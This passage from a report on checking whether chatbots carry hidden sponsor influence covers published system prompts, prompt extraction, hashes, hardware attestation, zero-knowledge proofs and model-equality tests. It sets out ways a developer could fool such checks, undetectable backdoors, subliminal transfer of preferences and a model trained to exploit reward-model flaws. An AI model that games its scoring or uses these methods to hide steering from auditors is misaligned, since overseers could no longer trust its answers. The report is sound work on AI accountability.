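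The chance of catching a sponsor's line is probably lower than the Grok cases suggest. Many people watch Grok for signs of Musk's politics, and screenshots of political bias spread quickly. Few people would post a screenshot of a sentence about mattress reviews. An advertiser would also have no reason to pay for anything as conspicuous as the South Africa replies.

A sponsor's instruction can also look harmless in a published prompt. If a developer instructed a chatbot to treat pressure relief as the most important quality in a mattress, a reader might take this for sensible advice. The instruction would also favour foam mattresses, and a trade association might have paid for it. A published prompt shows what the developer told the model, but someone would still have to examine the developer's contracts to find out why.

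Musk's plan to let advertisers pay to appear in Grok's suggestions gives outsiders a specific reason to want current prompts. The repository would be an obvious place to look for instructions that carry out the plan, but it doesn't include anything xAI has added since November 2025.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. The archive does not cover the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. It also omits the descriptions of tools that the model receives, as Willison noticed in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute found was still the case in 2026. This gap is significant because a shopping assistant's tool description could include an instruction to search one retailer before the others.

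An archive of fixed prompts also can't include text added during a conversation, such as a web page the model retrieves or a safety reminder that software inserts when a subject looks dangerous. A payment could affect either without changing the published prompt.

Even so, the archive lets readers judge instructions in which Anthropic has an interest. In June 2026 the company suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August, Anthropic tells the model to confirm the suspension accurately, avoid giving personal opinions and point users to the company's own statement. Because the text is public, a critic could object to that last instruction.

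OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt. It publishes the Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words that describes how its models should behave, but the system prompt could still contain a sponsor's instruction that contradicts it. The prompts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are public. One version from April 2026 told the model never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless clearly relevant.

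Willison also found evidence of hidden text in OpenAI's API, where customers write their own system prompts. In August 2025 he asked GPT-5 for the date without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. The model was evidently receiving text that Willison had not written. Another user extracted what appears to be that text, including an instruction to keep answers fairly short, but Willison could not confirm the wording.

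OpenAI could strengthen its promise of answer independence by publishing ChatGPT's full prompt, including the tool descriptions. Google DeepMind and Meta do not publish their deployed models' prompts either, so OpenAI's secrecy is common in the industry and is weak evidence of its intentions.

### Checking a published prompt

Outsiders can compare a published prompt with one they extract from the chatbot. They ask the model in several ways to copy out its instructions. If it returns the same long text each time, the text is probably real, because an invented prompt would tend to vary. Willison recovered the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode this way. A community collection called *System Prompts Leaks* holds prompts for later models, including Grok 4.2, but xAI's repository has no current version to compare with the Grok 4.2 prompt.

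If an extracted prompt contains a sponsor's line that the published one lacks, the developer needs to explain the difference. A match between the two is weaker evidence, because a model with a search tool can find the published prompt online and repeat it. Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, might have copied the ordinary Grok 4's prompt this way. Developers can also instruct a model to keep its prompt secret, as xAI does in one part of Grok Build.

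A complete and accurate copy of the system prompt from one conversation doesn't show what other users get. Suppose a developer adds a sponsor's line to the prompt in one conversation in 1,000. A researcher who extracts the prompt from 500 random conversations has a 39% chance of seeing the line. The researcher could improve the odds by first asking about something a sponsor might sell, such as mattresses, in case the software adds the line only when the subject comes up.

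The published file may also contain blanks. xAI's repository consists mainly of templates that software fills in for each conversation. In 2024, for example, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. A developer could publish the real template and still put a sponsor's message into one of the blanks.

Finally, the prompt does not reveal preferences in the weights. Grok 4 looked up Musk's views without being instructed to, and training could likewise make a model favour a sponsor even if it was told to give independent advice in its published prompt.

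### Change logs, hashes and advance publication

A dated change log would record every version of the prompt, when it went live, who approved it and why. Outsiders have to keep copies, because the developer controls the dates and can easily invent them. Willison, for example, turned Anthropic's archive into a GitHub-style history and gave the files invented dates so that readers could browse the changes in order. A developer could use the same method to backdate a correction. If an independent organisation saved the log every hour, it could expose later editing.

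A cryptographic hash could connect the log to individual answers. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct two texts that give the same one. The developer would attach the prompt's hash to each answer. The user's browser could then hash the published prompt and check that the two strings match.

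Search results and users' details differ between conversations, so one hash of everything would match nothing in the public log. With H as the hash function, the developer could instead attach three hashes:

H(fixed prompt), H(tool descriptions), H(all other text ‖ r)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and r is a random number that prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the private text. Anyone could check the first two hashes against the log. The developer would store the private text and r, and an auditor could check them against the third hash months later to confirm that the developer had not replaced the text with a cleaner version after sending the answer.

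The table compares how the log and the hashes would deal with a developer that wanted to hide a sponsor's influence.

| What the developer does | Change log | Hashes with each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a sponsor's line for a week without logging it | Misses it | Show a mismatch |
| Sends the line only to some users | Misses it | Show those users a mismatch |
| Puts the line in a search result | Misses it | Preserve the evidence for an auditor |
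| Trains the preference into the weights | Misses it | Miss it |
| Attaches the clean prompt's hash to a steered answer | Misses it | Miss it |

The last row is the main weakness, because the developer calculates the hashes itself. Special hardware could prove which prompt had run. Without it, outsiders have to trust the developer's hashes, though a hash is a more specific claim than a general promise. A developer that lied would have to build software to attach false hashes, which would involve more employees and give regulators clear evidence of intent.

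Requiring the developer to publish prompts before deployment would let people object to a line before it affects any answers. The developer's software could block any prompt whose hash had not been in the public log for 24 hours. The person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 would then have had to publish the change first or also disable this check.

Developers sometimes need to fix a prompt faster than that, as xAI did in July 2025. An exception for urgent changes would allow this, but it would need limits so that developers couldn't use it for every change. For example, an urgent change could go live as soon as it is published, but expire after three days and be barred from naming any company or product.

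The safety and security chapter of a voluntary EU code of practice already asks developers to provide the system prompt in a report on each model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code, and xAI has signed that chapter. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public, and a prompt can change many times after a model's release.

### Whether publication helps wrongdoers

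Publishing a prompt can tell people how to get round its safety rules. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted the rules xAI had published on GitHub. They forbade sexual material involving children but told Grok that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Anyone planning to abuse Grok could learn from this how to word a request. Publication also let critics see that the rule was dangerously lenient, and Tech Policy Press cited it as evidence of Musk's responsibility.

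Keeping a system prompt secret offers only limited protection, because people keep extracting unpublished prompts. A determined attacker can find the prompt or try different wordings until one works, while ordinary users don't know what the developer told the model.

Some details may still be worth hiding, such as a list of phrases that trigger a check for weapons research. The developer could withhold that passage, publish its length and hash, and let an outside auditor confirm that it contains nothing about companies or products. The passage should be short, because the developer could hide a sponsor's instruction in any secret text.

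Sellers might also misuse published prompts. If a developer published an instruction for its chatbot to prefer pages with statistics and expert quotations, mattress makers would fill their pages with both. Sellers can already discover such preferences by experiment, and publication would at least give small sellers the same information as large ones.

Competitors could also copy a published prompt. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode largely out of written instructions, so a prompt can have commercial value. But users extracted that prompt anyway, and Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts for more than two years while becoming one of the most valuable companies in the industry.

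## Cryptographic attestation: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its extension to model weights

A developer that calculates its own hashes could attach the hash of a clean prompt to a steered answer. With attestation, hardware calculates the hashes instead. A chip in the server records which software and model the server is running, then signs the record with a key that the developer can't extract. Apple has used attestation since 2024 to support a promise about users' data. An AI developer could use it to show which model and prompt produced an answer.

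### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but their hash is a short string, often 64 characters, that doesn't reveal them. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model and later show that it is still using the same model.

A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes one character of the message, the check fails.

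Trusted hardware combines hashes and signatures. The manufacturer puts a private key inside a chip designed never to release it. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, and the server's owner can't edit the list of hashes. The chip signs the list for anyone who asks. Many processors can also run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an encrypted area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. A user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but doesn't have to trust the server's owner about what software is running.

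### How an iPhone checks a server

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) processes requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a chain of checks that begins before anyone makes a request:

1. Apple enters the hashes of each release of its server software in a public log. It also publishes the software for researchers to download.
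2. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed, and measures what it loads.
3. A user's device asks for the server's attestation, which contains those measurements and a public key for encryption.
4. The device checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the public log.
5. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the request so that only a server with the matching private key can read it. If either check fails, the device sends nothing.
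6. The server answers and deletes the request.

Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove or alter one unnoticed. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single string remains. Anyone who saved an earlier final string can check that the current log still contains everything the old one did.

The device runs these checks before it discloses anything, even for users who have never heard of attestation. If users had to compare hashes by hand, they would probably never do it.

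Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to show that its servers use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it and hide it from Apple's staff. Apple left out the usual remote-login tools for administrators. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so Apple can't easily single out one person's requests and send them to a doctored server. Preventing this kind of targeting would also help outsiders check a chatbot for sponsored influence, because a sponsor's version is hard to find if it reaches only a few chosen users.

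### What researchers have been able to confirm

Anyone with a suitable Mac can use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to download each release, check the log and run the server software in a virtual machine. Apple has also released some of the source code and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that one outside researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw that could have exposed sensitive information. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the entry for that flaw in a public register of software flaws, lists the affected releases.

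*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. As Apple promises, PCC's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. But the servers did not check credentials as documented. A credential meant for a single request worked between two and five times, and the servers accepted another credential whose signature the researchers had blanked out. Apple's published source code includes the missing signature check, so someone who only read the code would have wrongly concluded that the servers performed it.

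Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let an outsider compile the source code and get exactly the published program. Researchers therefore have to study compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. They also have little access to Apple's models. The research tools came with demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues had to build their own way of questioning the real one. They repeated some questions to find out whether Apple had changed the model during their study.

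Apple also commissions an outside audit of how it sets up and protects PCC's servers, with a new report every quarter. The auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services. If Apple's model favoured a mattress brand, neither this audit nor the public log would show it.

The remaining weakness is that the company making the promise also makes the servers and chips. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the guarantees to users limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A chatbot developer that rents servers with another company's chips could offer stronger proof, because it would need that company's help to create a false attestation.

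### Attesting an answer

To extend the scheme to answers, the developer would publish hashes of its weights W, its system prompt S and its serving code C, and combine them into one:

b = H(H(W) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(C))

As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The serving code must include the software that picks tokens, or a system like AdSteer could change the answer without changing b. An auditor examines all three parts for evidence of a sponsor's influence and signs b if satisfied. The weights can remain secret from everyone else.

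For each answer, the hardware then signs this statement:

Sign(b, H(question ‖ answer), n)

Here n is a random number that the user's device has just chosen, which stops the developer from reusing an old statement. The device accepts the answer if the signature comes from a genuine chip, b is in the public log, the auditor has signed b, and the rest of the statement matches the conversation. OpenAI could keep its ads under this scheme, because an ad below the answer is outside the signed text.

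Suppose the auditor has approved a bundle whose hash begins 71c4. A mattress maker then pays the developer to train a version that recommends its products more often, and the developer puts that version on a tenth of its servers. The prompt and code are the same, but the new weights give the bundle a different hash, which begins 9e02. The table shows what happens when the developer tries to pass this version off as the approved one.

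| What the developer does | What the user's device finds |
|---|---|
| Runs the new version and lets the hardware report it | 9e02 is not in the log |
| Adds 9e02 to the log | The auditor has not signed 9e02 |
| Writes its own statement that the server is running 71c4 | No genuine chip has signed the statement |
| Reuses a statement from an honest server | The random number and the answer's hash don't match |
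| Gets an honest answer, then has another program edit it | The answer's hash doesn't match |
| Persuades the auditor to approve 9e02 without noticing the bias | Nothing wrong |

In the first five cases, the chance of discovery is close to 100% for any user whose device makes the checks. An outsider using ordinary behavioural tests might need thousands of answers to notice the same swap.

The device's software has to be trustworthy too. If the developer's web page does the checking, the developer can change the page so that every answer passes. An app or browser extension from an independent organisation would avoid this, provided its code is open to inspection.

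### Search results, updates and experiments

Attestation works best for a fixed program whose data is all on the server. A chatbot asked about mattresses may first search a catalogue on another company's machines, where payment could influence the ranking without changing anything the hardware measures.

Apple has faced a version of this problem as PCC has grown. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's revised security guide now covers settings that Apple can change while a server is running, tools that the model can call, and a way to retrieve data from servers outside the protected system. The retrieval method protects the user's privacy by hiding which records the model requested, but it doesn't show who influenced those records.

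A chatbot developer could put its ranking code in the bundle and publish a hash of the catalogue each day. This would prevent secret changes to the code, but a merchant could still pay to influence the data, for example a column called "quality score". An auditor would have to find out where the numbers in that column came from. For pages from the open web, the developer could only record what the model received, for the auditor to examine later.

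Frequent updates would also be difficult to handle with a single combined hash, because editing one word of the prompt would require the auditor to approve the whole bundle again. It would be more practical to approve the weights and the prompt separately. The auditor might study new weights for weeks, but could use software to approve most prompt changes by checking that they name no company or product. The approvals would also need an expiry date, or the developer could return to an old version after the auditor had discovered a bias in it.

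Developers also run many versions at once to see which one users prefer. Each would need its own log entry, which would at least show outsiders how many versions there were. But a series of properly logged and approved changes could still gradually shift the answers towards paying merchants.

Apple promises to publish its Private Cloud Compute software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates reach users first. A developer with the same rule could finish a two-month campaign for a sponsor before any outsider had read the code. The log would preserve the evidence, so the developer could still be caught later. Requiring an auditor to approve each version before release would be a better safeguard.

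### Services and prototypes since 2025

Other companies have begun to offer private AI services like Apple's. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2025), which summarises a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, mentions Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and a preview service from Microsoft's Azure. Mortensen's company sells a similar service, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

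Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle users' requests, but at launch it had only promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system but noted limits in its coverage. One concerned the attestation and encryption between the servers that receive requests and those that run the model, which would be crucial to proving which model had answered.

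In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and NVIDIA. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a tamper-evident list of all the hardware there. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple introduced these protections gradually over the summer. An AI developer could use the same arrangement so that one dishonest or careless chip maker could not defeat the scheme.

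NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* illustrates how much there is to measure. For a reference design that runs proprietary models on protected machines, it lists firmware versions, security settings for the processors and graphics chips, hashes of the system image, and many other items. An auditor would have to decide which of these could affect a model's answer.

All these services set out to protect users' data. A research prototype comes closer to proving something about the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have the developer load its weights into an enclave and the auditor load the test questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the result, so neither side sees the other's secrets. When the developer later puts a model into service, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes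 with a signature over

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model, p the user's prompt, x the answer and R the audit result. For paid steering, R could be the rate at which the model recommends various companies' products. The developer couldn't prepare its model for the test questions because it would never see them.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a small model by current standards, and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, which appears to leave out the cost of the enclave and compare only an ordinary processor with a graphics chip.

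Schnabl and colleagues attribute the high overhead largely to hardware that could not use a graphics chip, and they expect an overhead as low as fivefold with newer equipment. Apple and Google already run much larger services on specialised AI chips, so the prototype is a poor guide to the overhead a major developer would face.

Security researchers have also found weaknesses in several kinds of trusted hardware, some of which can be exploited only with physical access to the machine. Physical access is a greater concern here than in most uses of attestation, because the party with a motive to cheat may own the servers. Revoking compromised chips and using hardware from two manufacturers would reduce the risk.

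### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted chip. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, then sends an answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one is computationally infeasible.

These proofs require a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Faster proofs may follow, but a chatbot could not provide one with every answer at anything like that speed.

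The developer may not have to prove every answer. It could publish a hash of every question and answer, and an outside body could later pick some at random and demand proofs for them. If the developer had used a sponsor's version of the model for 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes per proof, the sample would take about 75 hours of computing, which a large company could easily supply.

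Statistical tests are far cheaper and need no help from the developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers come from the same model. They send both sources the same prompts, then measure how similar the replies are within each set and between the sets:

D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

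The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources match at 10, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle the replies between the two sources many times and calculate D again each time. If few of the shuffled values reach 4, the sources probably differ.

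Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and each test cost less than $1. In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77% of the time.

After the researchers briefly fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, the test also detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Training a model to favour a mattress maker might likewise change its answers on unrelated subjects, so a tester could detect that the model had changed without having to guess who the sponsor was.

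However, outsiders need answers from an unaltered version of the model to use the test. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models' weights secret. ChatGPT's earlier answers are a poor substitute because updates unrelated to the sponsor also change its answers, and the earlier answers may already reflect the sponsor's influence.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest service could avoid such tests. It could use the substitute for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. Using a compressed version of the genuine model was sometimes enough to avoid detection. Classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service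 that replaces the model for only a small share of requests, which saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

False alarms are the opposite problem. In one set of experiments in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged 78% of cases in which a different model had answered. It also flagged 8% of cases in which the service had only slightly changed how randomly the same model picked its words, and 61% of cases in which it had changed how long the model reasoned. A company that adjusted reasoning time to save money could therefore be suspected of selling influence.

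Passing Gao and colleagues' test is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify an honest service. Outside testers also see very little of a commercial chatbot. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to make up for this by examining the reasoning summaries that accompany a model's answers.

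| Method | What it can show | Reported cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The answer came from a logged model, prompt and program | 48 times an ordinary graphics chip in a 2025 prototype, with five times expected on newer equipment | Users must trust the chip makers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer came from weights with a published hash | Almost 15 minutes for one run of a mid-sized model in 2024 | Too slow to accompany every answer |
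| Statistical test | Two sets of answers probably came from different models | Less than $1 per service in 2024 | Needs unaltered answers for comparison |

### Identity is not innocence

All three methods in the table address which model answered, not whether a sponsor influenced that model. If the developer trains a preference for the mattress maker into the weights before the audit, publishes their hash and gets the auditor's approval, every later attestation will still be valid.

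Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated the same limit for privacy. They built a small imitation of the PCC service that authenticates photographs, and entered two programs in its log. Both programs passed every check and returned identical versions of 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which they could reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. They quote an earlier paper's warning that cryptography "is not suitable for certifying behavior".

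The result is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers approved both programs themselves. In Apple's system, someone inspecting the published software might find the code that saved the data, but model weights contain no such code for an inspector to find.

There is also a theoretical limit to what inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor makes a classifier give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret signal. In the paper's first construction, the backdoor changes the model's answer only if the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, however many times they query the model.

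Their second construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The person who trains the model chooses some of its starting numbers so that they look random but create the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers certain simple kinds of model and has not been extended to large language models, but it shows that an auditor can't promise to find every backdoor by studying the weights, however long they spend.

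Paid steering is easier to detect than these backdoors in one respect. A mattress maker wants to influence customers who don't know any secret signal. If the model recommends the company's mattresses more often in ordinary conversations, a large enough test can measure the difference. The company could instead hide the signal in its own web pages, so that the model favours its mattresses only after retrieving one of those pages. An auditor who tested the model with made-up pages would miss this, but one who let it search the real web could still notice the bias.

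### Looking for a hidden preference

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find out what someone had secretly trained a model to do. The researchers taught a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about the training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

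Four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed. The teams also knew they were looking for something unusual, whereas an auditor of a commercial chatbot would not know whether there was anything to find. Still, the result supports giving auditors the training data as well as the weights, because the data are the best place to look for the origin of a preference.

For that, the auditor has to know that the developer has handed over the data it really used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proofs of training data, which let a developer show which data produced a given set of weights. The developer keeps a record of the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor takes one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result is close to the next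 copy. The match won't be exact because computers carry out the calculations with small variations. The auditor can also test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models tend to memorize recent examples for a while.

Repeating the whole training process would take as much computing as the original, so the auditor has to choose which parts to repeat. If a sponsor's text affected one of 1,000 stretches of training, repeating 20 random stretches would have only a 2% chance of including it. Repeating all of the final fine-tuning would be more sensible, because it usually takes far less computing than the earlier training and is a convenient place to add a preference. This would still miss a sponsor's text in the earlier stages.

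A complete set of training data may also fail to reveal a planted preference. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model. A developer could use this method to pass on a preference for a mattress brand, and an auditor who searched the data for the brand's name would find nothing.

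The auditor would do better to ask where each part of the data came from, including which model had written it. If some of the fine-tuning data had no good explanation, the developer could repeat the fine-tuning without it. Comparing the two models' recommendations would show how much that data had changed the answers, even if nobody could detect a sponsor's influence by reading it. The auditor would still need the developer's contracts to learn whether somebody had paid for the change.
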